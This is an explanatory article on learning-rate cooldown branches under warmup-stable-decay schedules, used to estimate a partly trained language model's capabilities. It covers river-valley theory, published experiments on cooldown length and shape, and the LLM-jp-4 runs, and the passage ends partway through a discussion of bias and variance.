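# Learning-rate cooldown branches as estimates of what a model still in training can do

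## What is a cooldown branch, and what does it measure?

A cooldown branch is a copy of a partly trained language model that a developer trains briefly at a falling learning rate and then tests, while the original model continues training. Developers use these branches because a model in the middle of training often performs well below what the text it has already processed could support, and lowering the learning rate recovers most of the difference. Estimating dangerous skills during training, such as the ability to break into computer systems, gives a developer time to prepare safeguards before the model is finished.

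### Pretraining, steps and checkpoints

Pretraining is the first stage in building a language model. The model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and its task is to predict text. Given the beginning of a document, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. It would be zero if the model always gave that token a probability of 1. Developers also compute the loss on text held out of training, which is called the validation loss, and lower is better.

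Training moves in steps. At each step the software runs a batch of text through the model, works out how the loss on that batch would change if each weight moved, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. In its simplest form the rule is:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The gradient gives the slope of the loss for each weight, and the learning rate, η, sets how far the weights move. The number of tokens in a run is the number of steps times the batch size times the sequence length. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026), a report on a family of open Japanese models, describes a model with 8.6 billion weights whose first phase took 3 million steps, each on 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens, so it trained on about 6.3 trillion tokens in that phase.

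Most large runs use a more elaborate rule called AdamW. It keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the recent gradients and one of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second to get the direction and relative size of the move. Such an average reaches back roughly 1/(1 − β) steps, where β is its decay setting (Xu 2026, *Survey of Optimizers*). The LLM-jp-4 run uses settings of 0.9 and 0.95, so its averages reach back about 10 and 20 steps. The two averages form the optimizer's state. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, usually with this state, from which training can resume.

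### The cosine schedule and its fixed length

Developers change the learning rate over the course of a run according to a schedule. Nearly all schedules begin with a warmup, a short climb from zero to a peak value, because large gradients at the start can make training unstable. For years the usual choice after that was the cosine schedule, which brings the rate down along half a wave of the cosine function. With W for the number of warmup steps, N for the total number of steps and a final rate of zero, the rate at step n is:

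rate(n) = ½ × peak × (1 + cos(π × (n − W) / (N − W)))

Many runs lower the learning rate to about a tenth of its peak instead of to zero, which adds a constant to the formula but doesn't change its shape.

The cosine formula includes the total N, so the planned length affects the rate at every step after warmup. After 1 trillion tokens, the rate is zero if the developer planned the run to end there, half the peak if the plan was 2 trillion tokens, and about 85% of the peak if it was 4 trillion. Models on these three plans would have seen the same amount of text, but only the first would have trained at the low rates at which the loss falls fastest.

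In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the DeepMind paper that introduced the Chinchilla model, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) measured how performance changes when the cosine learning-rate schedule is longer than the training run. They trained models for a fixed number of steps, with cosines 1 to 5 times that length. Performance dropped clearly once the cosine was more than 25% too long, and they concluded that a developer has to fix the length of a run before it begins. A model trained for 1 trillion tokens on a cosine meant for 2 trillion is the same as the halfway checkpoint of a 2-trillion-token run, so their experiment also shows how far a cosine run's intermediate checkpoints fall short of models whose cosine ended at that point.

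Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024) found the same with a model of 36 million weights in *MiniCPM*, a report on two small models from Tsinghua University and the company Modelbest. They compared runs at 20, 40, 60 and 80 tokens per weight, and at each length the loss was lowest with the cosine planned to end at that point. *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (2024) uses a fitted equation to suggest why other cosines do worse. If the cosine is too long, the rate has not been fully lowered, and if it is too short, the model gets too little training at a high rate.

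A developer can't get good results by just running a finished cosine schedule for longer. According to *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues, 2024), the learning rate at the end of the schedule is generally too low for much further progress, and raising it again makes the loss jump, after which training recovers only slowly. To find out how good a cosine-trained model would be at several training lengths, a developer therefore has to train it from scratch for each length.

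### Warmup-stable-decay

The warmup-stable-decay schedule, or WSD, keeps the high rate and the lowering of the rate apart. The rate climbs to its peak, stays there for most of the run, and comes down only in a final stretch called the cooldown (many papers call it decay or annealing). Write C for the number of cooldown steps:

| Phase | Steps | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Warmup | n < W | peak × n / W |
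| Stable | W ≤ n ≤ N − C | peak |
| Cooldown | N − C < n ≤ N | peak × f(n) |

The function f falls from 1 at the start of the cooldown to zero, or close to it, at the end. It can be a straight line, but Hägele and colleagues found that f = 1 − √x, where x is the fraction of the cooldown completed, gave a lower loss. This curve drops steeply at first, so the rate is at half its peak a quarter of the way through the cooldown.

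Researchers working on image models had used a trapezoidal schedule with the same shape as WSD by 2022, but it spread among language-model developers in 2024, when Hu and colleagues named it and Hägele and colleagues tested it against cosine at many run lengths. It is common in full training reports from 2025 and 2026. *Xmodel-2.5* (2025) describes a small model trained with WSD on 1.4 trillion tokens, and *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a run whose stable phase alone took about 20 trillion. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025), which presents a set of reference models for comparing datasets, first tuned a cosine schedule and then switched to WSD, which matched or beat the best cosine loss and made it easier to resume from intermediate checkpoints and extend runs.

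Real runs depart from the table in ways that affect checkpoint tests. *MiniLingua* (2025), which trained a small model for European languages, held the learning rate at 0.0025 for 40,000 steps and then cut it to 0.0005 when progress slowed, long before the cooldown in the last 10% of the run. The Xmodel-2.5 run doubled its batch size partway through the stable phase. Hu and colleagues saw one model's loss drop as soon as they enlarged the batch, and suggested that a larger batch may act much like a lower learning rate. A checkpoint saved after either change is probably already slightly cooled, so cooling it fully should improve it less.

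### How to make a branch

In the WSD table the total length N appears only in the point at which the cooldown starts. Two runs planned for 2 trillion and 20 trillion tokens, with the same peak rate and the same data, follow the same path until the shorter one begins to cool. A developer can therefore train one long run and decide afterwards where a shorter one would have ended:

1. Save a checkpoint of the main run during the stable phase. It should hold the weights and the optimizer's state, and also the step count and the position in the training data, so that the copy continues exactly where the main run stood.
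2. Copy the checkpoint and leave the original untouched.
3. Train the copy for C more steps while lowering its learning rate from the peak towards zero.
4. Test the cooled model, on validation loss, on benchmarks or on whatever skill is of interest.
5. Continue the main run from the saved checkpoint, still at the peak rate.

The main run must continue from the saved checkpoint because the cooled copy, like a finished cosine run, has a learning rate too low to learn much more, and raising it would make the loss jump. With spare hardware, the main run can keep training while the copy cools.

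If a branch left out the optimizer's state, AdamW's averages would restart from zero, and the first steps of the cooldown would differ from those of a run that had simply carried on. *Joint Flow-Matching Posteriors for Overlapping LISA Galactic Binaries* (2026), which trains a neural network to analyse gravitational-wave signals, therefore saves the run's whole state every four passes through the data. The paper also explains how to choose the branch's length. If the cooldown is to take up a fraction c of the finished run and the branch starts after k passes, the branch must end at k/(1 − c) passes. By the same formula, a branch that leaves the main run at 4 trillion tokens with a cooldown of one fifth would end at 5 trillion.

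Developers can cool a copy of the model as often as their computing power allows. Hägele and colleagues trained one small model for 200,000 steps and cooled a copy every 20,000 steps. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) reports a 170,000-step run with copies cooled at three points, using the same data as in the stable phase. Liu and colleagues trained an 8.6-billion-weight model and cut branches that ended at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens. In each branch, the model's scores rose quickly once the learning rate began to fall.

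A branch's token count includes the tokens it trains on while cooling. The 2.1-trillion-token branch of LLM-jp-4 cooled for 100,000 steps, or about 0.2 trillion tokens, so it must have left the main run near 1.9 trillion. The fair comparison is with the main run's raw checkpoint (one tested without any cooldown) at 2.1 trillion tokens. If the branch were compared with the raw checkpoint at 1.9 trillion, part of its advantage would come from training on about a tenth more tokens.

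### Two meanings of "the finished model"

When people say that a mid-run checkpoint underestimates the finished model, they may mean either of two finished models. Suppose a main run is at 2 trillion tokens and will end at 10 trillion. The first is the model the developer would have today if the whole schedule had been planned to stop at 2 trillion. The same-budget gap is the difference between that model and the raw checkpoint, which have processed the same number of tokens and differ only in how the learning rate changed. The second is the model that will exist when the run reaches 10 trillion. The end-of-run gap is the difference between that model and one cooled today.

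A cooled checkpoint can match a model whose whole run was planned for the same token budget, and the evidence for this is good, though mostly small in scale. Hägele and colleagues trained models of 33 million to 360 million weights at 10, 20 and 30 tokens per weight. With a cosine schedule, they trained each model from scratch three times, once per length. With WSD, they trained each model once, to the longest length, and cooled copies at the three token counts. The paired models reached almost the same validation loss throughout. Hu and colleagues likewise found that a model cooled from a stable-phase checkpoint matched the loss of a cosine run planned for that length. They could also return to the checkpoint, continue training at the high rate and later match a longer cosine run. Hägele and colleagues caution that they measured only loss, not performance on downstream tasks. A match in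 loss makes a match in skills likely, but someone would have to test whether it holds for a particular dangerous skill.

The match also depends on the peak learning rate. A branch shares its main run's peak, which developers choose for the full length of the main run. Xu cites work on a schedule called Power Scheduler in which the best peak is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tokens. By that rule, a branch cut a quarter of the way through the main run would have trained at about half the best peak rate for a run of its own length, so it may end slightly below the best model its tokens could have produced. The rule is an empirical fit and may not hold everywhere, but *WSqD* (2026), which proposes a schedule for runs of unknown length, also treats the best peak as dependent on run length. In its experiments, the peak rate of the strongest WSD baseline is tuned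 again each time the run is extended.

A cooldown cannot close the gap to the end of the run, because the copy has not trained on the text that the main run has yet to reach. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula to their training runs in which the part of the loss that comes from limited data is inversely proportional to the number of tokens raised to the power 0.28. By this formula, five times the tokens would remove about 36% of that part. Later changes to the training recipe also widen the gap. The LLM-jp-4 branch at 2.1 trillion tokens had a fifth of the final model's pretraining, all of it before the share of mathematics and code increased at 6.3 trillion. It also lacked the 1.2 trillion tokens of mid-training, which mixed in question-and-answer data, and the fine-tuning that turned the model into an assistant.

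On any one test, the gap between a raw checkpoint and the final model is the same-budget gap (the gain from cooling the checkpoint now) plus the change from the rest of the run. The second part shrinks as the run goes on. If the developer changes neither the data nor the cooldown, it reaches zero when the main run starts its own cooldown, because a branch cut there is the final pretrained model. The same-budget gap remains in full at that point, so a raw checkpoint from the last day of the stable phase can still score much worse than the final model.

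## Why does the loss fall so fast when the learning rate is lowered?

During a cooldown, the loss falls much faster than before, even though the weights move less at each step. In every layer of their model of 2.4 billion weights, Hu and colleagues found that the largest change in any weight from one checkpoint to the next grew and shrank with the learning rate. The loss barely fell during the stable phase, despite large changes in the weights, and then fell quickly during the cooldown. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also reports that the loss improves much faster as soon as the rate starts to fall, whereas under a cosine schedule the improvement slows towards the end.

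The best-known explanation is in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2025), which conjectures that the loss of a language model is shaped like a river valley, and that training at a high learning rate makes progress along the river that doesn't show in the loss until the rate is lowered.

### The river valley

The loss is like the height of a landscape with one dimension for each weight, where a direction is a combination of changes to many weights. A small move in a steep direction raises the loss sharply, while in a flat direction the loss falls gently for a long way. Wen and colleagues compare the flat direction to a river and the steep ones to the mountainsides above it. They split the loss into a river component, which is the loss at the nearest point on the river, and a hill component, which is the extra loss from being up the mountainside.

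The loss can be pictured as height in a steep-sided valley, with a river running gently downhill along the floor. Each training step uses only a small batch of text, so its gradient is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the text. The noise keeps pushing the weights up the valley's sides, and later steps bring them back down. At a high learning rate, the weights bounce widely from side to side but travel quickly along the river. At a low rate, they stay near the river but travel slowly. When a developer lowers the rate after a long stretch at the peak rate, the bouncing dies down and the weights sink towards a point on the river that they could not have reached so soon at a low rate.

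### How large the bounce is

The simplest valley has a single steep direction. Let y be the distance from the valley floor and γ the curvature (how quickly the slope increases with distance), so that the loss above the floor is γy²/2. The true gradient is γy, and the batch adds random noise with standard deviation σ. With learning rate η and a fresh random number ξ of mean 0 and variance 1, each training step gives:

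new y = (1 − ηγ) × y − ησξ

The average of y², written V, then follows

new V = (1 − ηγ)² × V + η²σ²

The factor (1 − ηγ)² shrinks V at each step and the noise adds η²σ². The two effects balance when V = ησ² / (γ(2 − ηγ)). Multiplying by γ/2 gives the average extra loss at a constant learning rate:

excess loss = ησ² / (2(2 − ηγ))

With γ = σ = 1, the excess loss is about 0.026 at η = 0.1 and about 0.0025 at η = 0.01, so a tenfold cut in the learning rate removes about 90% of it. When ηγ is small, the excess is close to ησ²/4, which doesn't depend on the curvature. Higher curvature keeps the weights closer to the minimum, but it also raises the loss more for a given distance from it, and the two effects nearly cancel. The formula also fits the drop in loss that Hu and colleagues saw when they enlarged the batch. If the examples are independent, doubling the batch halves σ², so it lowers the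 excess about as much as halving the learning rate.

The excess loss takes time to reach its new level. The difference between V and its steady value is multiplied by (1 − ηγ)² at each step, so about 13% of it remains after 1/(ηγ) steps. With γ = 1, this takes 10 steps at η = 0.1 and 100 steps at η = 0.01. A lower rate leads to a lower loss but takes longer to get there, so a cooldown needs more than a few steps.

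A high learning rate is useful when the loss also falls gently in a second direction, called the river. Suppose the loss starts at 3 and the river has a slope of 0.01. Each step then lowers the river component of the loss by η × 0.0001, where η is the learning rate. Run A trains at a rate of 0.1 for 1,000 steps and then at 0.01 for 100 more, while Run B trains at 0.01 throughout.

| | River component | Hill component | Total loss |
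|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, step 1,000 | 2.9900 | 0.0263 | 3.0163 |
| Run B, step 1,000 | 2.9990 | 0.0025 | 3.0015 |
| Run A, step 1,100 | 2.9899 | 0.0057 | 2.9956 |
| Run B, step 1,100 | 2.9989 | 0.0025 | 3.0014 |

At step 1,000, Run A looks worse, although it has gone ten times as far along the river. Its loss then falls by 0.0207 in 100 steps, and only 0.0001 of that comes from further travel along the river. The numbers are invented, but the loss follows the shape of a real WSD curve.

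Wen and colleagues prove a more general version. They define the river as a curve on which the gradient points along the flattest direction, and they assume that it turns slowly and that every other direction is much steeper. For gradient descent without noise, they show that the weights stay close to the river and that their progress after t steps is about η × t. With noise, and assuming the river is also straight, the expected loss is the loss at the point the weights have reached along the river plus a hill component proportional to η. During a cooldown, the hill component falls in proportion to the learning rate, and progress along the river equals the sum of the learning rates over the steps.

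Their theorem puts the hill component at (d − 1)ησ²/2 for a model with d weights, twice what the calculation above gives for d − 1 steep directions. The variance they derive in their appendix agrees with the smaller value, but the proof of the theorem leaves out the ½ in γy²/2. The mistake doesn't affect the argument, which needs only that the excess be proportional to the learning rate.

### Evidence from real training runs

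In *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025) trained copies of one model of 210 million weights while lowering the learning rate along differently shaped curves. Each time, the validation perplexity (the exponential of the loss) followed much the same shape as the learning rate, although the final perplexities differed.

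Hu and colleagues recorded the gradient at every step while training a model of 0.2 billion weights whose cooldown began at step 8,000. Once the learning rate began to fall, the gradients shrank, and successive gradients mostly pointed in similar directions. The same change can occur in the valley with one steep direction. At a steady rate, successive gradients there are slightly opposed on average, because when noise pushes the weight one way, the next gradient pulls it back. If the rate suddenly drops to well under half its previous value, the weight is further from the floor than it would be after settling at the new rate, so many steps in a row pull it the same way.

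Hägele and colleagues measured the loss along the straight line between a model's weights before a cooldown, W₀, and its weights after, W₁. Each point on the line, (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁ for t between 0 and 1, is a model that can be tested. The loss fell smoothly all the way from W₀ to W₁, so there is no barrier between them and the cooled model lies in the same basin as the checkpoint it came from.

Wen and colleagues tested the river valley picture on a model of 124 million weights. They trained it at a constant learning rate and mixed the weights of its checkpoints at 20 billion and 25 billion tokens in varying proportions. The loss was lower in the middle than at either end, as it would be if the two checkpoints sat on opposite walls of a valley. When they instead cooled a copy from 20 billion to 25 billion tokens, the loss fell steadily along the line from the starting checkpoint to the cooled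 copy. They got the same two shapes with other starting points and shorter stretches of training. They also cooled copies of two stable-phase checkpoints and mapped the loss on a plane through the results. The loss was much flatter between the two cooled models than between a raw checkpoint and its own cooled copy.

The steep directions seem to contribute little to lasting progress. *AMUSE* (2026) and *Through the River* (2025), two papers on training methods, cite experiments in which researchers removed part of each weight update. Training still worked when they removed the part along the steepest directions, but the training loss did not fall when they kept only that part.

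Dremov and colleagues plotted the loss around the weights at several points during a cooldown. One axis ran from the checkpoint before the cooldown to the final model, and the other followed ten ordinary optimizer steps. A valley along the first axis was clear at the start, fainter halfway through, and replaced by a basin at the end. The optimizer's steps ran almost at right angles to the valley.

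Dremov and colleagues also tried to separate the scatter of the weights from their position along the river. They cooled four copies of one checkpoint on four different portions of data and averaged the weights of the resulting models. The average beat the individual models because the random displacements partly cancelled. But a single longer run over all four portions, with one cooldown at the end, did better than any of the averages. This result is expected if averaging removes the hill component of the loss and only more training at a high learning rate moves the model further along the river, though they caution that this might change for models trained for longer.

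### Predictable and uncertain tokens

Wen and colleagues suggest that language models have such a valley because the next token is more predictable in some contexts than in others. They demonstrate this with an invented language in which the model has to predict a resident's name from their city. In some cities nearly everyone has the same name, and in others the names are mixed.

For each city, they show that the total curvature of the loss at its lowest point equals 1 − Σp², where p runs over the shares of the names. A city with shares of 90% and 10% has a curvature of 0.18, and one with shares of 40%, 30% and 30% has 0.66. When the model gives one name a probability close to 1, a change in its weights hardly alters its prediction, so the loss is flat there. Raising that probability further still lowers the loss a little, so the loss continues to slope down. In a mixed city, the loss is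 lowest when the model's probabilities match the shares exactly, and each resident in the training data pulls those probabilities towards one name. The variance of this pull has the same formula as the curvature, so the noise is strongest where the loss curves most sharply.

A small model trained on 1,800 cities of each kind reproduced the WSD loss curve, with slow progress and then a sharp drop. Wen and colleagues then wrote the data as sentences and fine-tuned a language model with 0.1 billion weights on them twice, once at a constant rate, as in the stable phase, and once with a falling rate, as in the cooldown. The falling rate helped most in the cities with the most mixed names, with a rank correlation of 0.39 between a city's uncertainty and its gain. In the predictable cities, the model trained at the constant rate had the lower average loss.

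A correlation of 0.39 is moderate, and it comes from a small model and an artificial language. Wen and colleagues suggest that predictable tokens in real text often carry facts, while uncertain ones reflect the many ways to say something. If so, a cooldown should lower the average loss more than it improves factual recall. But the two effects can't be fully separate, because the benchmark scores of the LLM-jp-4 branches also rose quickly as the rate fell. The experiment gives developers who test dangerous skills a reason not to assume that a given drop in loss improves every skill equally.

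### Limits of the theory

The theorems assume one flat direction and treat all the others as steep, whereas earlier studies that *AMUSE* summarises found a few steep directions and many more flat ones. Even the city language breaks this assumption. By Wen and colleagues' formula, the version with 3,600 cities and ten names would have about 19,800 flat directions out of 36,000. The theorem on noise also assumes a straight river with no noise along it, a small learning rate and plain gradient descent, whereas real runs use AdamW. For a winding river with noise, Wen and colleagues offer only a simulation with two weights. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) extends the theory to momentum, a running average of gradients like the one in AdamW, and finds that momentum speeds up travel along the river mainly by allowing a higher learning rate. The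 theory explains why the loss should drop roughly in line with the learning rate, but it isn't enough to calculate the size of the drop for a particular model.

The valley is better established than Wen and colleagues' explanation of it. *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (Belloni, Noci and Orvieto, 2026) compared a language model of 160 million weights with a convolutional network, a type of image model, of 334,000 weights trained to sort small pictures into ten classes. Both networks had the characteristic WSD loss curve, with a valley in the loss between two stable-phase checkpoints and a steady fall across the cooldown. In both, the path at the start of the cooldown also ran through steeper directions than the path just before it. An image classifier doesn't predict the next word, so the ambiguity of language can't be the only cause of the valley. However, the image network needed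 a cooldown of 35% of the run to equal a cosine schedule, compared with the 20% used for the language model. The paper also tested only one small network of each kind, so it provides little evidence about how the valley changes with size.

The one-direction calculation also assumes fixed curvature, but in practice curvature rises. Hu and colleagues found that the curvature along the path of training grew about tenfold in the cooldown. Their measure could rise just because the path turns toward directions of higher curvature, but Belloni and colleagues measured the largest curvature in any direction and found that it tended to increase too, in both networks. Lowering the learning rate may cause this rise. In the formula for y, a step ends farther from the valley floor than it began when ηγ exceeds 2, so the weights can't settle in a valley with curvature above 2/η. Lowering η raises this limit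 and lets the weights enter narrower valleys that they could not stay in before. The cooldown would then move the weights to a new region as well as bring them closer to the floor of the old one.

Another explanation needs no valley. Schaipp and colleagues, whose work Belloni and colleagues test, noticed that the loss curve of a WSD run closely resembles a bound from convex optimization, the mathematics of bowl-shaped functions. The simplest textbook bound of this kind, for the average excess loss over T steps at a constant rate, is:

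average excess loss ≤ D² / (2ηT) + ηG² / 2

Here D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, and G is an upper limit on the size of the gradients. As in the river valley, one part shrinks as the sum of the learning rates over the run grows, and the other is proportional to the current rate.

A language model's loss is not bowl-shaped, so Belloni and colleagues checked whether it behaves like a bowl along the path of training. At nearly every point they sampled, the downhill direction had a component towards the run's final weights, as it would in a bowl. AdamW's updates also pointed in the same general direction as those of plain gradient descent. The test uses the run's own endpoint as the bottom of the bowl, so it describes only the region the run passed through. Both explanations lead to the same expectation for cooldown branches, so a developer can use a branch without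 choosing between them.

### How much of the drop is new learning

If the river-valley account is right, a raw checkpoint is a better model with noise added to its weights, and the cooldown removes most of that noise. The lower loss would then mostly reflect progress made in the stable phase. In support of this, Hägele and colleagues recovered part of the drop without a cooldown by averaging the model's weights over a window of steps in the stable phase. Averaging involves no further training, so the run already contained the information needed for that part of the drop.

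Some of the drop in loss still comes from new learning. In the theory, progress along the river equals the sum of the learning rates, so a cooldown that lowers the rate linearly to zero adds half as much progress as the same number of steps at the peak rate. If such a cooldown is the last fifth of a branch that otherwise runs at the peak rate, it accounts for a ninth of the branch's progress. Wen and colleagues argue that this progress is worth keeping. In their tests, a main run that resumed from the cooled model did slightly better than one that resumed from the checkpoint before the cooldown, for the same total computation.

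The same sum explains the same-budget gap. A raw checkpoint with as many tokens as the branch was trained at the peak rate throughout, so it has travelled further along the river, by about 11% in this example. The branch still scores better because the drop in the hill component more than makes up for the lost distance. This explanation also fits the result for the predictable cities, where the constant-rate model did better.

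The model also remembers some of the text it trains on during the cooldown. After the runs had ended, Dremov and colleagues measured the loss on each training batch. The checkpoint from before the cooldown had its lowest loss on the batches it had seen most recently. After the cooldown, the loss across batches in training order was U-shaped, and the last batches had little effect on the model because the learning rate was close to zero when it trained on them. A cooled branch is thus a checkpoint that has settled and has also learned a little more, mainly from the earlier part of its cooldown.

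Where a branch leaves the main run can also distort the estimate. At a high learning rate, the loss sometimes jumps and takes a while to recover. Wen and colleagues found that starting a cooldown shortly after such a spike typically raised the final validation loss by at least 0.01, and by 0.02 in one case with a model of 0.1 billion weights. They advise waiting until the loss has settled or branching from a checkpoint saved before the spike. The spikes did not appear when they repeated the experiments on a different dataset, so the problem depends on the run, and a developer should check the recent loss curve before choosing a checkpoint to cool.

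## How long must the cooldown be to match a fully trained model?

In most published tests on language models, a cooldown lasting 10% to 20% of the run is enough to match a cosine schedule of the same length. Longer runs can get close with a smaller share. In the longest such comparison, at about 2 trillion tokens, extra cooldown still helped.

A branch is usually compared with a model trained on a cosine schedule that ends at the same number of tokens, and it closes the same-budget gap if it performs as well. If the cooldown is too short, training stops before the branch gets the full benefit of lowering the learning rate, so tests of the branch understate how good a model the developer could have had by then. If it is too long, the branch has to leave the main run earlier and spends more of its tokens at low learning rates, where it makes little long-term progress. A long cooldown also takes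 more computing time.

### Tests on smaller models

Hu and colleagues cooled copies of a model with 36 million weights from checkpoints at 40, 60 and 80 tokens per weight. From each checkpoint they ran one cooldown of a tenth as many tokens as the model had already seen, and another of only 2 tokens per weight. The 10% cooldowns gave the best results, with losses equal to or below those of matching cosine runs. At the last checkpoint, the shorter cooldown was only 2.5% of the tokens already seen, and it fell short. Their chart has only these two lengths, so it doesn't show whether 20% would have been better.

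Hägele and colleagues tried many more cooldown lengths, in runs of 15,000, 25,000, 35,000 and 50,000 steps with a model of 124 million weights. The loss dropped below that of the cosine run when the cooldown took between 10% and 20% of the steps. Cooling for more than about 20%, even for most of the run, lowered the loss little further. The pattern was the same at three peak learning rates and with a model of 210 million weights. The team used 20% for most of their other experiments.

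In their 200,000-step run, which covered about 20 billion tokens, they also tried a cooldown over only the last 10,000 steps. This 5% cooldown almost matched the cosine run. They concluded that the share of training needed to match cosine shrinks as runs get longer, as long as the cooldown has enough steps in absolute terms. However, the cosine run was a fairly weak baseline, because they had not tuned its peak learning rate for that length and its rate ended at a tenth of the peak. They found elsewhere that ending a cosine schedule at a lower rate improves its loss.

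For their paired models of 33 million to 360 million weights, which all had 20% linear cooldowns, Hägele and colleagues plotted the perplexity of each cosine run against that of its cooled counterpart and fitted a straight line:

cosine perplexity = 0.99 × cooled perplexity + 0.23

By this line, a cooled model with a perplexity of 20 corresponds to a cosine model at 20.03, and one at 40 corresponds to 39.83. The match depended on choosing a suitable learning rate for each schedule. The constant rate in these runs was half the peak of the cosine schedule. This makes the total learning rate over a run similar for both, since the cooled runs averaged 45% of the cosine peak and a cosine that ends at a tenth of its peak averages 55%.

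The first version of their paper measured only loss, but the version published at the NeurIPS conference adds tests of skills. A model with 1 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, and the team scored it on a set of common multiple-choice benchmarks covering school and university subjects, science questions and everyday reasoning. The average scores were:

| Schedule | Average benchmark score |
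|---|---|
| Cosine, ending at a tenth of the peak | 46.26 |
| Cosine, ending at zero | 45.88 |
| 20% cooldown, linear | 46.20 |
| 20% cooldown, one minus square root | 46.23 |

The cooled models trailed the best cosine run by 0.03 and 0.06 points. To test often during training, the team cut the large benchmarks to 1,000 questions each, and differences this small are well within the noise of such tests. A longer run of 460 billion tokens also matched cosine. So did an 8-billion-weight model, but it trained for only 12 billion tokens and the team compared only the training perplexity. Some benchmark scores improved abruptly when the cooldown began, as the loss does, but others didn't, and Hägele and colleagues leave the reason to further research.

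Wen and colleagues trained models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights in runs of 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens, and found that the final loss hardly changed when the cooldown took 8% to 12% of the run. This narrow range gives little evidence about cooldowns of 3% or 20%. With 10% cooldowns, the largest difference in loss from a cosine run of the same length was 0.006, or about 0.6% in perplexity. Their main run resumed from each cooled model instead of going back to the checkpoint before the cooldown, so this figure is for a slightly different method from the branches described here. Starting a cooldown just after a loss spike did more harm than changing its length within the 8% to 12% range.

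### LLM-jp-4, a run of trillions of tokens

The tests above stop at a few hundred billion tokens, and frontier developers train on far more. Liu and colleagues cooled each of their three LLM-jp-4 branches for the same 100,000 steps, so the share of the run spent cooling fell from one branch to the next:

| Branch ends at | Steps in total | Steps of cooldown | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 trillion tokens | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10% |
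| 4.2 trillion tokens | 2,000,000 | 100,000 | 5% |
| 6.3 trillion tokens | 3,000,000 | 100,000 | 3.3% |

Liu and colleagues tracked progress with llm-jp-eval and Swallow, evaluation suites that mix Japanese and English tasks. Scores rose quickly at the start of the cooldown, even in the branch that cooled for only 3.3% of its run. Liu and colleagues took the third branch as the finished model of the first phase.

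In the second phase they trained for another 500,000 steps on a mixture with more mathematics and code, and cooled for the last 50,000. Each of these steps processed four times as many tokens as before, so the cooldown covered about 0.42 trillion tokens, or 4% of the 10.5 trillion the model had seen by then. The scores again rose sharply, most of all on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, and on the chain-of-thought version of BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

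Both tests need a series of correct steps, which may be why they gained most. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it will solve an eight-step problem about 43% of the time. If the cooldown raises the success rate per step to 93%, the model will solve it about 56% of the time. Liu and colleagues don't test this explanation. Their training mixture also included a small GSM8K collection, sampled at the highest weight they used, so some of the gain on that test may come from familiarity with its style. If the first explanation is right, raw checkpoints should understate long, multi-step skills more than they understate simple recall.

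The branches show that even a short cooldown brings a large gain, but not how much was left to gain. Liu and colleagues did not train an 8.6-billion-weight model on a cosine schedule to 6.3 trillion tokens, so we don't know how far the third branch fell short of such a model. They did compare cooldowns with cosine schedules on a proxy model, a stand-in that takes less compute to train, at two training lengths. At 100,000 steps, a cooldown of 20,000 steps already gave a lower final loss than cosine. At 500,000 steps, or about 2 trillion tokens, long cooldowns beat cosine on loss and on the combined Japanese and English scores, and performance improved with every increase in cooldown length they tried.

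Based on those runs, they chose 100,000 steps, which would be 20% of the longer proxy run but is only 3.3% of the real first phase. If longer cooldowns help at 500,000 steps, they probably help at 3 million too, so the third branch was likely further from its best possible score than the first. In that case, the model improved more between the first and third branches than the rise in scores shows. This matters to developers choosing between a fixed number of cooldown steps and a fixed share when comparing branches along one run.

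### The shape of the cooldown

Two cooldowns of the same length can end at different losses, depending on how the learning rate falls. In the formulas below, x is the fraction of the cooldown completed, and the learning rate is given as a fraction of its peak value. The averages are calculated from the formulas.

| Shape | Rate | At x = 0.25 | At x = 0.5 | At x = 0.75 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
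| Linear | 1 − x | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| One minus square root | 1 − √x | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Lowered linear 0.7 | 0.7 × (1 − x) | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Inverse-linear, to a tenth | 1 / (1 + 9x) | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

Besides the linear and one-minus-square-root cooldowns, Hägele and colleagues tested three other shapes in runs of 50,000 steps. The one-minus-square-root shape performed best, including when they halved the peak learning rate or shortened the cooldown to 10%. Its lead over the linear shape grew with the length of the run. They also tried smaller powers than the square root, in the form 1 − xᵃ. Setting a to 0.1 or 0.2 gave clearly worse results, because the learning rate was very low for most of the cooldown. Values between 0.2 and 0.5 made almost no difference.

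To find out why shapes differ, Dremov and colleagues gave all the cooldowns of their 210-million-weight model the same length, 6,600 steps after 26,400 before the cooldown, or 20% of the run. For each shape they repeated the cooldown with the same data in several different random orders. They also trained reference models that cooled for five times as long, repeating the same data, and averaged the weights of those models to get one strong model, m*. With mᵢ for the model from the i-th data order and m̄ for the model made by averaging the weights of all the mᵢ, they split the extra loss in two:

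average loss of the mᵢ − loss of m* = (loss of m̄ − loss of m*) + (average loss of the mᵢ − loss of m̄)

They call the first bracket bias, which measures how far the centre of the group of models is from a better solution, and the second variance, which measures the extra loss caused by the scatter of the models around that centre. In terms of the river valley, high variance roughly means the weights are still on the valley's sides, and high bias means they haven't travelled far enough along the river.

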